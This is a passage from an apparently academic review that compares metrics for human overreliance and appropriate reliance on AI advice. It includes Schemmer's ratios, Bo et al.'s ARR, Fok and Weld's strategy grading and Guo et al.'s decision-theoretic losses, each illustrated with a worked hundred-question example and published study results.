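In their 2024 synthesis for Microsoft, Passi and colleagues credit these measures to Schemmer and colleagues but calculate them differently. They measure correct AI reliance as the percentage of all correct outputs that the user agrees with, including those that match what the user already thought. They describe correct self-reliance as keeping a right answer despite wrong advice, but measure it as the percentage of all incorrect outputs that the user disagrees with. For the hundred questions, the denominators become 90 and 10 instead of 34 and 4.

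This makes no difference for a user who copies everything, who scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance either way, but it does matter for other users.

| | RAIR | Agreement with correct outputs | RSR | Disagreement with incorrect outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 34/34 = 100% | 90/90 = 100% | 0/4 = 0% | 0/10 = 0% | 90 |
| Ignores the assistant | 0/34 = 0% | 56/90 = 62% | 4/4 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% | 60 |
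| Sides with whichever is right | 34/34 = 100% | 90/90 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% | 94 |

By Microsoft's measure, a user who never looks at the assistant's answers achieves 62% correct AI reliance, because their own answers happen to match that share of the assistant's correct ones. Schemmer and colleagues recorded users' first answers to rule out this kind of coincidence. A user who resolves every disagreement perfectly achieves only 40% correct self-reliance, because 6 of the assistant's 10 incorrect answers match mistakes the user had already made. To reach 100%, the user would have to reject answers that they and the assistant had both given.

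Passi and colleagues also write that a value of 1 indicates optimal appropriateness of reliance. The original defines appropriateness of reliance as a pair of numbers, so no single value can express it.

### An adaptation to language models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted the ratios to advice from a language model. They sort each disagreement by whether the participant followed the model and whether following it would have improved their answer. Positive model reliance (PL) means following advice that helps, and negative model reliance (NL) means following advice that harms or makes no difference. Positive self-reliance (PS) means rejecting advice that would not have helped, and negative self-reliance (NS) means rejecting advice that would have. From these they calculate three measures:

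relative LLM reliance (RLR) = PL / (PL + NS)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = PS / (PS + NL)

appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) = RLR / (1 − RSR)

The last measure divides the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice. A value of 1 means that they follow both equally often, like the user who copies all hundred answers. A higher value means that they are more likely to follow helpful advice than unhelpful advice.

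Because the ratio combines two numbers into one, it can hide large differences in score. Someone who accepts all 34 corrections in the hundred questions and 2 of the 4 misleading answers scores 92, while someone who accepts 17 corrections and 1 misleading answer scores 76, yet both have an ARR of 2. The ratio is also undefined for a person who never follows a misleading answer, since it would require dividing by zero.

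The more important change concerns questions with more than two options, where a person and a model can give different wrong answers. If the person then switches to the model's answer, Schemmer and colleagues' formulas leave out the switch because the person's first answer was wrong, while Bo and colleagues count it as overreliance. Since the advice does not improve the answer, they think people should preferably work on the problem themselves and learn from it. Keeping a wrong answer can therefore count as positive self-reliance if the model's answer is also wrong.

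Bo and colleagues asked 400 participants to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice that the experimenters had generated beforehand with GPT-4o, and answered again. The experimenters showed good and bad advice about equally often. One group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an argument from which they had to work out the answer.

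| | RLR | RSR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers both raised RSR significantly, so they would have looked successful in a study that measured only overreliance. Participants in these groups also appeared to take less of the helpful advice, but those decreases were not significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ARR, and it did so only on the logic questions. Participants had been right on just 36% of these questions before the advice, so they probably often had to choose between two wrong answers. The RSR values in the table therefore partly measure whether people kept one wrong answer instead of adopting another.

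In the jar task, wrong advice could still help if it was closer to the true number than the participant's estimate, so Bo and colleagues counted relying on such advice as positive reliance. They also had to decide how far someone must move towards the advice to have relied on it. Participants relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any movement of more than 1% of the distance counted, but in 32.7% if only near-total adoption counted. For the group with ordinary advice, switching from the looser threshold to the stricter one raised RSR from 0.15 to 0.68. No version of the advice significantly improved the ARR at any of the three thresholds Bo and colleagues report in detail.

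### Three names for the same answer

Casolin and colleagues relabel all eight combinations according to three views. The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view is from Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, from 2023 work by Cabitza and colleagues, concerns how strongly the technology influences people and whether its influence helps or harms them. The labels for a user who copies every answer are as follows.

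| | Number | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant right | 34 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Only the user right | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Both right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Both wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

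The same hundred answers contain 10 cases of overreliance under the traditional view, 4 under the appropriateness view and 38 under the dominance view. The dominance count is so high because it includes every case in which the user gave up their own answer for the AI's, even when this corrected a mistake. Overreliance can therefore be beneficial under the dominance view, which is close to a contradiction in ordinary language. A writer using that view has to add the word "detrimental" to describe what the other views call overreliance.

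The dominance view also has its own formula for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Let N be the number of cases, D the number in which wrong advice made the user abandon a right answer, and B the number in which the user kept a right answer despite wrong advice:

automation bias = [D / (N − D)] / [B / (N − B)]

A value above 1 means that people followed the AI into error more often than they resisted it. For the user who copies everything, D is 4 and B is 0, so the formula divides by zero. If the user caught one of the 4 errors, the value would be about 3.1.

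No view has become standard. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view. The traditional view was more common in earlier studies, and the appropriateness view did not appear until 2023. Raees and Papangelis call for a framework that unifies the three views, and note that researchers have hardly explored which measures would suit generative AI.

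### Users with no first answer

RAIR and RSR depend on a first answer, but many people consult an assistant because they do not have one. Experimenters can make participants answer first, but this changes what they are measuring. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), a study of brain teasers with 130 participants, those who had to attempt each problem before using ChatGPT did better and sent it more prompts than those who could use it from the start. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people in a hurry overrelied more if they saw the AI's advice before making their own attempt rather than after. Without time pressure, the order made little difference to overreliance.

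Schemmer and colleagues suspect that participants in the hotel-review experiment became attached to their first answers, which could explain the low RAIR. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) similarly describes delayed advice as a way to reduce overreliance, but one that may increase underreliance. If first answers do have this effect, experiments that record them probably make people look more independent than they are in everyday use.

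Bo and colleagues defend the procedure by arguing that some people work this way, such as a student who solves a problem and then checks the solution with ChatGPT. They also think that paid participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to engage with the task, so their overreliance would be artificially high. But they concede that answering first is itself a way to make people think, and they expect many users to skip it as language models become more common.

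Researchers could also compare groups instead of individuals. *ChatBench* (2025) had some users answer each question alone before consulting a chatbot, but had others go straight to it because its designers suspected that answering first would make the experiment less realistic. A separate group without assistance could supply the missing baseline. Suppose 40% of people get a question wrong alone, but only 10% do when a correct assistant is available. If the assistant led nobody from a right answer to a wrong one, it corrected three-quarters of those who would have been wrong, giving a RAIR of 0.75. This method can measure average reliance, but it cannot identify which people relied on the assistant.

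To recover individual first answers, Schemmer and colleagues suggest modelling how people solve the task without AI and using the model's predictions instead. They call this an approximation too. The predictions would have to be accurate, because RSR often depends on very few cases. Only 4 of the hundred questions count towards RSR, so wrongly predicting the user's first answer to even one of them would mean calculating the ratio from the wrong set of cases.

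Some studies of language models don't collect a first answer from participants. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) measured reliance as agreement between a participant's answer and the model's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured it as the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the advice and the text participants submitted. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose measuring textual similarity, for sentences as well as paragraphs, and suggest tracking how much a user adopts over a conversation. Similarity measures suit long answers better than checking whether a participant switched between two options. But a submission can resemble the advice because the user would have written much the same thing anyway, and similarity does not show whether adopting the text was a good idea.

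All these replies assume that the user would have given some answer without the assistant. Under the definition, overreliance requires abandoning a right answer, so a user who had no view at all cannot overrely. Read strictly, the definition oddly implies that the lawyers in the Avianca case did not overrely when they accepted ChatGPT's invented precedents, because they had no correct list to abandon.

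A defender could treat "I know of no such decision" as the lawyers' first answer, in which case they overrelied by abandoning a right answer for a false one. The careful and careless lawyers would then each get the same verdict as they would from counting accepted errors. If having no view counts as a right answer whenever the assistant is wrong, every incorrect output that a user with no view accepts counts as overreliance, and the denominator of RSR becomes the total number of incorrect outputs, as in Microsoft's version.

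## Judging reliance by expected performance

A researcher needs an answer key to count the errors a user accepted or the right answers they gave up, but the user does not have one when deciding. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this usual standard, which depends on whether the answer was correct, outcome-graded reliance. They proposed strategy-graded reliance instead, under which a user should accept an AI's answer if one would expect the AI to do better than the user, and reject it otherwise. Overreliance then means accepting an answer when one would expect the user to do better.

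Judged by the overall record in the hundred questions, the user who copies every answer therefore never overrelies.

### Earlier versions

The idea predates its name. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued in 2008 that whether reliance is appropriate depends on how it affects performance. If an automated system is right 99% of the time and a person only 50%, the person should always rely on it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, adds that Wang and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from measures of reliance that lack a benchmark. For instance, a researcher who knows that someone agrees with a machine 95% of the time can't tell whether that is too often without also knowing how accurate the person and the machine are.

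Schemmer and colleagues quote Talone's (2019) definition of appropriate reliance as the pattern of behaviour most likely to lead to the best performance by person and machine together. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in Talone's *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, participants guarded the perimeter of an area while a robot searched inside it for target objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some surroundings and 10% reliable in others. Participants who knew which factors affected its reliability relied on it more appropriately than those who did not, but making the robot's mistakes more serious made no difference. By Talone's definition, relying on the robot in the favourable surroundings was appropriate even if it then missed an object, because doing so was most likely to lead to the best performance.

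Wang and Talone consider patterns of behaviour over many decisions. Fok and Weld apply the same idea to single decisions, where it conflicts most clearly with grading by outcome.

### The argument against outcome grading

One premise of Fok and Weld's argument is that people should be able to apply a standard for reliance when they decide whether to rely. Judging reliance by its outcome does not meet this requirement, because nobody can do it until they know the result. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate for a patient to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky.

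The other premise is that two cases should be judged the same way if nobody can tell them apart. Suppose two people apply for bank loans with identical details, and an AI predicts that neither will default. One repays the loan and the other defaults. If reliance is judged by outcome, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately for the first applicant and overrelied on it for the second, although the applications gave the officer no reason to treat them differently.

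The premise about timing is easier to reject. A teacher can fairly mark an exam with an answer key the students did not have, because they could have worked out the answers. The loan officer could not have worked out who would default, so the second premise supports the argument better.

Fok and Weld attribute such cases to irreducible uncertainty, which arises when a result depends partly on factors that neither the person nor the AI can observe. A criminal's age may correlate with the chance of reoffending, for example, but nobody can predict reoffending perfectly. Where uncertainty is irreducible, trying to avoid outcome-graded overreliance can make decisions worse. If 90 of 100 people with identical loan applications will repay, and the AI predicts repayment for all of them, an officer who always follows the AI overrelies 10 times. An officer who rejects 10 of the AI's recommendations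 at random will, on average, avoid one default and turn away nine people who would have repaid. Overreliance falls from 10 cases to 9, but total wrong decisions rise from 10 to 18.

In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person has been right 60% of the time on some task, and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, it seems obvious that they should rely on the AI. Yet outcome grading counts their reliance as inappropriate on the one occasion in 100,000 when the AI is wrong.

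Strategy grading can also reverse the verdicts on the two lawyers. The careful lawyer accepted an overturned ruling that a legal database still listed as valid. This was not overreliance, because the lawyer's own research would have used the same database and could not be expected to do better. The verdict on the careless lawyer, who pasted in the assistant's citations without reading them, depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it often invents cases, the lawyer could expect to be more accurate working alone, so using its citations was overreliance even though every one was real. If it makes fewer mistakes than the lawyer would, the reliance was appropriate.

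### Four kinds of information

Fok and Weld list four kinds of information on which an expectation could be based. The simplest is past performance, and by that standard there is no overreliance in the hundred questions. They note that using past performance alone cannot produce complementary performance, since the user only does as well as the more accurate party.

The user may also know something about the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. Suppose the 4 questions that the user gets right and the assistant gets wrong are all about leap years, and the user knows that the assistant is weak on leap years. Copying the assistant's answers to those questions is then overreliance, and the count rises from 0 to 4. The count is also 4 under Schemmer and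 colleagues' definition, but they would include these cases whether or not the user could have recognised them.

An assistant's weaknesses are rarely so clear-cut in practice. Suppose instead that the 4 questions belong to a group of 12 about dates, of which the user gets 9 right and the assistant 8. The user is expected to do slightly better on this group, so strategy grading counts copying any of the assistant's answers to it as overreliance. But the user and the assistant disagree on 7 of the 12, and the assistant is right on 3 of those, so three successful corrections are classed as overreliance. Following the standard would still improve the user's overall result, since answering all 12 date questions alone and copying the rest would score 91 instead of 90.

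The third kind of information is the AI's recommendation. A user who knows that a system rarely gives false positives can accept its positive answers and scrutinise only its negative ones. Wang and colleagues similarly argued that, when a system helps soldiers tell friends from enemies, researchers should assess reliance on the label "friendly" separately from reliance on "unknown", because an unknown soldier may or may not be a friend.

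Suppose the assistant answers "yes" to 50 of the hundred questions and is always right, and answers "no" to the other 50 and is right on 40. Its "no" answers are then only 80% reliable. That is still better than the user's 60%, assuming the user does no better on these questions than on the others, so copying remains appropriate. Checking the "no" answers might be wise, but strategy grading has no category for checking, only for accepting and rejecting.

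Finally, the AI may explain its answer. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely helps unless the explanation lets the user verify the answer. If the AI's answer is that a maze has a way out and it draws the path, anyone can quickly check it by tracing the path. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the words that most influenced the label, the reader still has to judge the whole review. Fok and Weld compiled results from earlier studies covering 29 tasks. In the 5 where explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, working together brought no such improvement, and in the remaining 3 it did so even without explanations.

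If each of the assistant's hundred answers came with an explanation that the user could easily check, the user could identify all 10 errors and, because the questions are yes/no, correct them. Accepting any of the 10 would then be overreliance, so the count would be the same as under outcome grading. The more the user can know about each answer, the closer the two standards become.

### Avery and Blake

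Fok and Weld also use an example to show that people can rely on an AI equally well and still perform very differently. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. The AI gives explanations that let both people tell perfectly whether it is right. Each accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise solves the problem alone. If they are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest, their expected accuracy is:

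Avery: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55

Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Blake makes more than twice as many mistakes. Blake's mistakes do not count as overreliance because Blake rejected the AI's wrong answer before choosing a different wrong answer. With 1,000 categories, Blake and the AI are very unlikely to choose the same wrong answer.

The example shows that reliance and performance are different things, but it does not favour strategy grading. Avery and Blake both follow the best strategy on every image, so strategy grading cannot distinguish them either. A yes/no test of complementary performance also fails to distinguish them, since each does better with the AI than the person or the AI would alone. Only overall accuracy distinguishes them. Fok and Weld consider overall performance a better objective for evaluating a human-AI team, and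 they suggest that researchers either adopt strategy grading or avoid the term "appropriate reliance".

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) keeps a definition based on correctness, but examines what else is needed for appropriate reliance to guarantee better joint performance. Grading people's reliance strategies does not guarantee better joint performance either. Fok and Weld warn that performance may drop if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI.

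### Whose expectation counts

That warning makes sense only if "expected" means expected by the user. But the definition would then leave out the misjudgements most likely to mislead people. A user who believes that an assistant is never wrong could never overrely on it, and a user who greatly overrates their own ability could ignore it without underrelying.

The word could instead refer to the real odds, as it seems to in the 99.999% example. People would then be at fault for failing to act on facts they had no way of knowing. Participants in Talone's experiment who did not know what made the robot unreliable would have overrelied whenever they trusted it in surroundings where it was unreliable. The real odds that a single answer is right are also unclear. The answer to a sum is either right or wrong, and someone who knew enough about the question and the assistant could predict which. The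 odds would then be 0 or 1, and strategy grading would become outcome grading.

More plausibly, the standard depends on what a sensible person would expect from the evidence available to them. This reading fits Fok and Weld's list of four kinds of information, and it would apply differently to Talone's informed and uninformed participants. It leaves open how much evidence people should look for. The careless lawyer might have had no evidence that the assistant invented cases, but only because they never looked, and strategy grading has no rule about whether a user must check.

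A yes/no verdict also doesn't show how far apart the person's and the AI's chances of being right are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* raises this objection to outcome grading, but it applies to strategy grading too. Deferring to an AI that is 59% accurate counts as overreliance whether the person is 60% or 99% accurate.

"Performance" needs interpreting as well, since people may care about effort as well as accuracy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a version of the expected-performance standard without Fok and Weld's name for it. They compare the AI's chance of being right on a case, P(AI), with the person's chance of being right if they solve it alone, P(H). Let γ be the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort of solving the case. Accepting the advice has an expected value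 of P(AI)γ − (1 − P(AI))β. Solving the case has an expected value of P(H)γ − (1 − P(H))β − λ. A rational person therefore accepts the advice when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort counts as a loss of 0.2, the last term is 0.1. A person with a 75% chance of being right should accept advice that has a 70% chance, because the extra accuracy from deciding alone is not worth the effort. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, and stress that it can occur even when people are rational and have perfect information. The same choice would be appropriate if performance included the effort of deciding.

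Their experiment shows how hard it is to measure expected performance for both people and the AI. They needed images that people could be expected to classify better than the AI. They estimated people's performance from earlier annotators' answers, but for the AI they used whether its prediction was actually correct. The comparison was therefore based partly on actual outcomes.

### Which past cases are similar

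Even a user with good records must decide which to consult. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 test questions that a model answered with low confidence, of which the model got 46 (38%) right. Anyone who judged the model by its accuracy on the whole test would probably overestimate the model on these questions. People may also do worse than usual on them, so their own overall record could be just as misleading.

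Narrower groups of questions are more relevant but provide less evidence. An assistant that has answered one leap-year question correctly has a perfect record on leap years, which means very little. *Explain To Decide* describes a Bayesian formula, used in models of how people weigh evidence, that allows for this:

estimated accuracy = (number right + 1) / (total number + 2)

The formula gives an estimate of 67% after one right answer out of one, and 99% after 150 out of 150. For the leap-year questions, it gives the assistant 33% after a single wrong answer and the user 67% after a single right one. A user who learned the correct answer after each question would therefore have a reason to rely on themselves by the second question, but on the first they would have no record of the assistant's weakness. A user who discovers the weakness only in this way can overrely on at most 3 of the 4 questions.

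Records also go out of date. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, it may correct an old weakness or introduce a new one, and users cannot tell from the old model's record which has happened.

### Deferring without thought

If past performance is enough, the user could copy all hundred answers without reading the questions. Philosophers have discussed a similar policy towards human experts. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers "AI preemptionism", the view that when an AI is a recognised authority on a subject, its output should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for it relies on the AI's track record. If a source is reliably more accurate than you, mixing your own opinion with its answers risks making you less accurate.

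In the hundred-question example, a user who copied 90 answers chosen at random and used their own for the other 10 would score 87 on average, compared with 90 for copying everything. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for excessive reliance that conflicts with this result. It checks whether people accept advice more often than the system is accurate, so accepting more than 90 of the answers would be excessive. But a user who cannot tell which 10 to reject would lose points on average by accepting fewer.

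Lange rejects preemptionism because an AI may not have considered everything the user knows, while its success encourages people to assume that it has. Its answers also lack signs of hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them. In addition, a doctor who defers to an unexplained diagnosis gives up their own reasons and gets none in return. Lange proposes that users defer to a proven AI by default, but reconsider in four situations:

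- The question is outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Each of these situations gives the user grounds to lower their expectations of the AI, so strategy grading can account for them all. The two approaches differ more over the user's reasoning. Lange wants users to weigh the AI's answer alongside their own reasons, whereas strategy grading considers only whether they accepted the answer and whether the odds favoured doing so. It would give the same grade to a user who copied an accurate assistant because they liked its prose style and one who copied it after studying its record.

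Raees and Papangelis write that people who follow every decision of a more accurate system may perform better, but that this is "not appropriate" because they are merely complying. This objection is persuasive if the system's errors are systematic, but not if they are random, since thinking harder will not reveal random errors. There may be other reasons to want people to think, such as preserving their skills, but a standard based on expected performance on the present question does not include those reasons.

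### When the assistant is usually better

AI assistants now outperform most users on many factual tasks. If reliance is judged by an assistant's overall record, most people should accept nearly all of its factual answers, and underreliance becomes the more likely mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from AI, found some evidence of this, although it used Schemmer and colleagues' outcome-based categories. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to correct them, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI, as one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team too much.

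The same study shows how the two standards can disagree about underreliance. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate at which the team failed to adopt the correct advice rose to 64.5%. Outcome grading counts all of these failures as mistakes, but some may have been reasonable under strategy grading, because an answer is normally more likely to be right when a second opinion supports it.

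When reliance is judged by expected performance, users can still overrely on a very accurate assistant if they have relevant information that it lacks, because its general accuracy is then the wrong basis for deciding whether to rely on it. For example, a patient may have forgotten to mention an allergy, or an employee may know that a contract has changed since the assistant last had access to it.

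Researchers have been slow to adopt the standard. Raees and Papangelis sort recent experiments into three views, none of which uses expected performance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also defines appropriate reliance by whether the person or the AI was right.

Outcome-based scores can reward people for following a good general strategy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. The explanations made participants follow the AI more often overall, which improves the score whenever the AI is right often enough, but did not measurably help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

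Fok and Weld ask whether an AI with superhuman performance should operate independently, and they doubt that people who trust it blindly provide meaningful oversight. By their standard, a reviewer who approves everything relies on the AI appropriately if the AI is always more likely to be right and the reviewer cannot recognise its errors. Such a reviewer would never catch an error, though many organisations employ reviewers to do so.

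## Overreliance as relying more often than a rational user would

Fok and Weld judge reliance on a single answer by whether the AI or the user would be expected to do better. In *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead record how often a person takes the AI's answer when the two disagree, and calculate how often a perfectly rational person in the same position would take it. The person overrelies if their rate is higher. The conference version is titled *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

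Guo and colleagues object that the usual standard, accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones, can lead to opposite conclusions about the same user. Suppose a user in the hundred questions rejects 5 of the 34 corrections the assistant offers and copies everything else. The user scores 85, better than the 60 they would have scored alone but worse than the assistant's 90, so it seems they should have relied on it more. Yet 10 of their 15 mistakes came from accepting wrong answers and only 5 from rejecting right ones, so a researcher who sorted the mistakes by type would conclude that the main problem was overreliance. Guo and colleagues report that several published experiments contain the same contradiction.

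### The reliance level

The reliance level, γ, is the share of disagreements in which a person ends up with the AI's answer:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's own answer)

Pr(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Like RAIR and RSR, the formula leaves out cases where the user and the assistant already agree. The reliance level can be calculated without an answer key. The user who copies all hundred answers sides with the assistant in all 38 disagreements, so their reliance level is 100%.

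The rational user also has a reliance level, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate one. A person overrelies if their level is higher and underrelies if it is lower:

overreliance: γ(person) > γ(rational user)

underreliance: γ(person) < γ(rational user)

In decision theory, a rational user knows the available options, how the result will be scored, and how often each kind of case has each outcome. They then see a signal, which is everything visible at the time of the decision (here, the question, both answers and any explanation). They use it to update their beliefs and choose the option with the highest expected score. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) illustrates these steps with someone deciding whether to book a flight with an AI's help.

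Decisions can be scored on something other than accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for going without one in the rain and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. Suppose the person expects rain, a forecasting program does not, and the program is right in 60% of such disagreements. The person then loses 40 points on average by leaving the umbrella at home and 30 by taking it. A rational person would take the umbrella even though the program is usually right, so anyone who follows the program in these cases overrelies on it.

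### The baseline and the benchmark

To find out how much a person's choices cost them, Guo and colleagues calculate two scores for the rational user. The rational baseline, R∅, is the best score available to someone who must either always follow the AI or always follow the human. It is simply the better of the two scores alone:

R∅ = max(E[score of human's answers], E[score of AI's answers])

E means the expected, or long-run average, value. The rational benchmark, R, is the score of a rational user who can choose between the two answers afresh each time, after seeing the signal v:

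R = E[max(E[score of human's answer | v], E[score of AI's answer | v])]

The difference, Δ = R − R∅, is what the rational user gains by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues call it the value of rational complementation.

The values for the hundred questions depend on whether anything identifies the 4 questions where the assistant would mislead the user. If nothing does, all 38 disagreements look the same to the user, and the assistant is right in 34 of them. A rational user therefore always follows the assistant, so the rational level is 100% and a user who copies every answer does not overrely. The baseline and the benchmark are both 90, so Δ is 0.

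A rational user who can recognise the 4 questions keeps their own answers to them. This could happen if, for instance, the questions are all about leap years and the assistant is known to be weak on those. The rational level then falls to 34/38, or 89%, and the benchmark rises to 94. The baseline is still 90, so Δ is 4. The user who copies everything now overrelies, because they rely on the assistant for 100% of the questions and a rational user would do so for 89%.

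In practice, AI errors can come with no sign that they are wrong. In the quiz matches of *AI, Take the Wheel*, the models' reported confidence was near chance when the humans and the AI disagreed, so a rational team with nothing else to go on would have learned almost nothing from it about whom to believe. The study nevertheless measures overreliance as the share of cases in which a team abandoned a right answer after at least one of two AI agents guessed wrong. It gives the optimal rate as 0%, but a rational team would sometimes exceed that.

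### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

A person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI at the wrong rate, or by following it at the right rate in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues define a further score, the mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ. It is the best score anyone could get with the person's own reliance level. The calculation ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the human's, then follows the AI from the top of the list until it reaches the person's rate. If B is the score the person actually gets, the two losses are:

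reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Dividing by Δ expresses both as multiples of what a rational user would gain from choosing case by case. Their sum is 0 for someone who matches the benchmark and 1 for someone who does only as well as the better party alone.

If the 4 questions are recognisable, the best possible score with a reliance level of 100% is 90, which is also what the copying user scores. Their reliance loss is (94 − 90)/4 = 1 and their discrimination loss is 0. If the questions are not recognisable, there is nothing to gain, so both formulas divide by zero and the losses are undefined.

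Suppose a second user, Carla, follows the assistant in 34 of the 38 disagreements, including all 4 in which it is wrong, and rejects 4 of its corrections. She scores 86, but her reliance level is exactly the rational 34/38. By this definition, she does not overrely, even though she gave up a right answer all 4 times the assistant wrongly disagreed with her. Her mistakes appear instead as a discrimination loss of (94 − 86)/4 = 2. The table compares her with the copying user, with Ana and Ben from the complementary performance test, and with someone who ignores the assistant.

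| | Reliance level | Score | Rᵐ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 38/38 | 90 | 90 | 1 | 0 | Overrelies |
| Carla | 34/38 | 86 | 94 | 0 | 2 | Relies appropriately |
| Ana (rejects 1 misleading answer) | 37/38 | 91 | 91 | 0.75 | 0 | Overrelies |
| Ben (rejects 4 misleading answers and 4 corrections) | 30/38 | 90 | 90 | 1 | 0 | Underrelies |
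| Ignores the assistant | 0/38 | 60 | 60 | 8.5 | 0 | Underrelies |

Carla has the best verdict but the second-worst score because Guo and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for how often a person relies on the AI, and capture the rest in discrimination loss. This usage is awkward for anyone who wants the term to mean relying well. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) argues, on different grounds, that researchers often conflate reliance with the quality of decisions.

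A user can have a discrimination loss of 0 without being able to tell when the assistant is right. Someone who always copies the assistant and someone who always ignores it both have a loss of 0, because they treat all disagreements alike and so never pick the wrong ones to follow. The measure is informative mainly for people who follow the assistant in some disagreements and not in others.

The losses can also become very large when there is little to gain. In the earlier variation where the 4 misleading answers belong to a group of 12 questions about dates, a rational user would keep their own answers to those 12 questions and score 91. Δ is then only 1, so Carla's combined loss rises from 2 to 5 even though she still scores 86. Comparing losses between experiments is therefore risky unless each loss is reported with its Δ.

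Guo and colleagues have good reason to measure losses in points instead of by the distance between two reliance levels. If the human and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level from 0% to 100% gives the same poor score, so a person could be far from the rational level and lose nothing.

### Calculating what a rational user would do

Applying the definition to an experiment requires estimating what a rational user would have known. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be rearrested, giving 4,000 decisions. Calculating the baseline requires only the average scores of the human and AI predictions. To calculate the benchmark, a researcher would group decisions with the same signal and check whether the human or AI predictions scored better in each group.

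This grouping fails when every case is different, as with written reviews or detailed criminal records. If each case forms its own group, the simulated rational user effectively knows how it turned out and always chooses whichever answer was right. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting score as an upper bound on the benchmark. For a lower bound, they use a program to cluster similar cases and choose the number of clusters by testing on data they had set aside. A rational user who knows only a case's cluster has less information than a real rational user would, so this user's score is probably too low.

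The choice of bound greatly changes the benchmark for the hundred questions. An analyst who treated each question as a separate case would set the benchmark at 94, whether or not a user could have recognised the assistant's errors. The copying user would then always count as overrelying, and the rational standard would depend on hindsight, like the outcome-based definitions it was meant to replace. Guo and colleagues use the upper bound for their main results and report that repeating the analysis with the lower bound supported their conclusions.

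### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. They charted the scores and losses and described how these compare, but did not give numerical values for the losses.

Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People did better when they saw more information from the AI, and best when they saw both its verdict and its accuracy. But in almost all of the five conditions reanalyzed, the AI alone outperformed people working with it, and even a rational user would have gained only slightly from consulting the human's answer. Because the potential gain was so small, Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people and AI together can outperform either alone.

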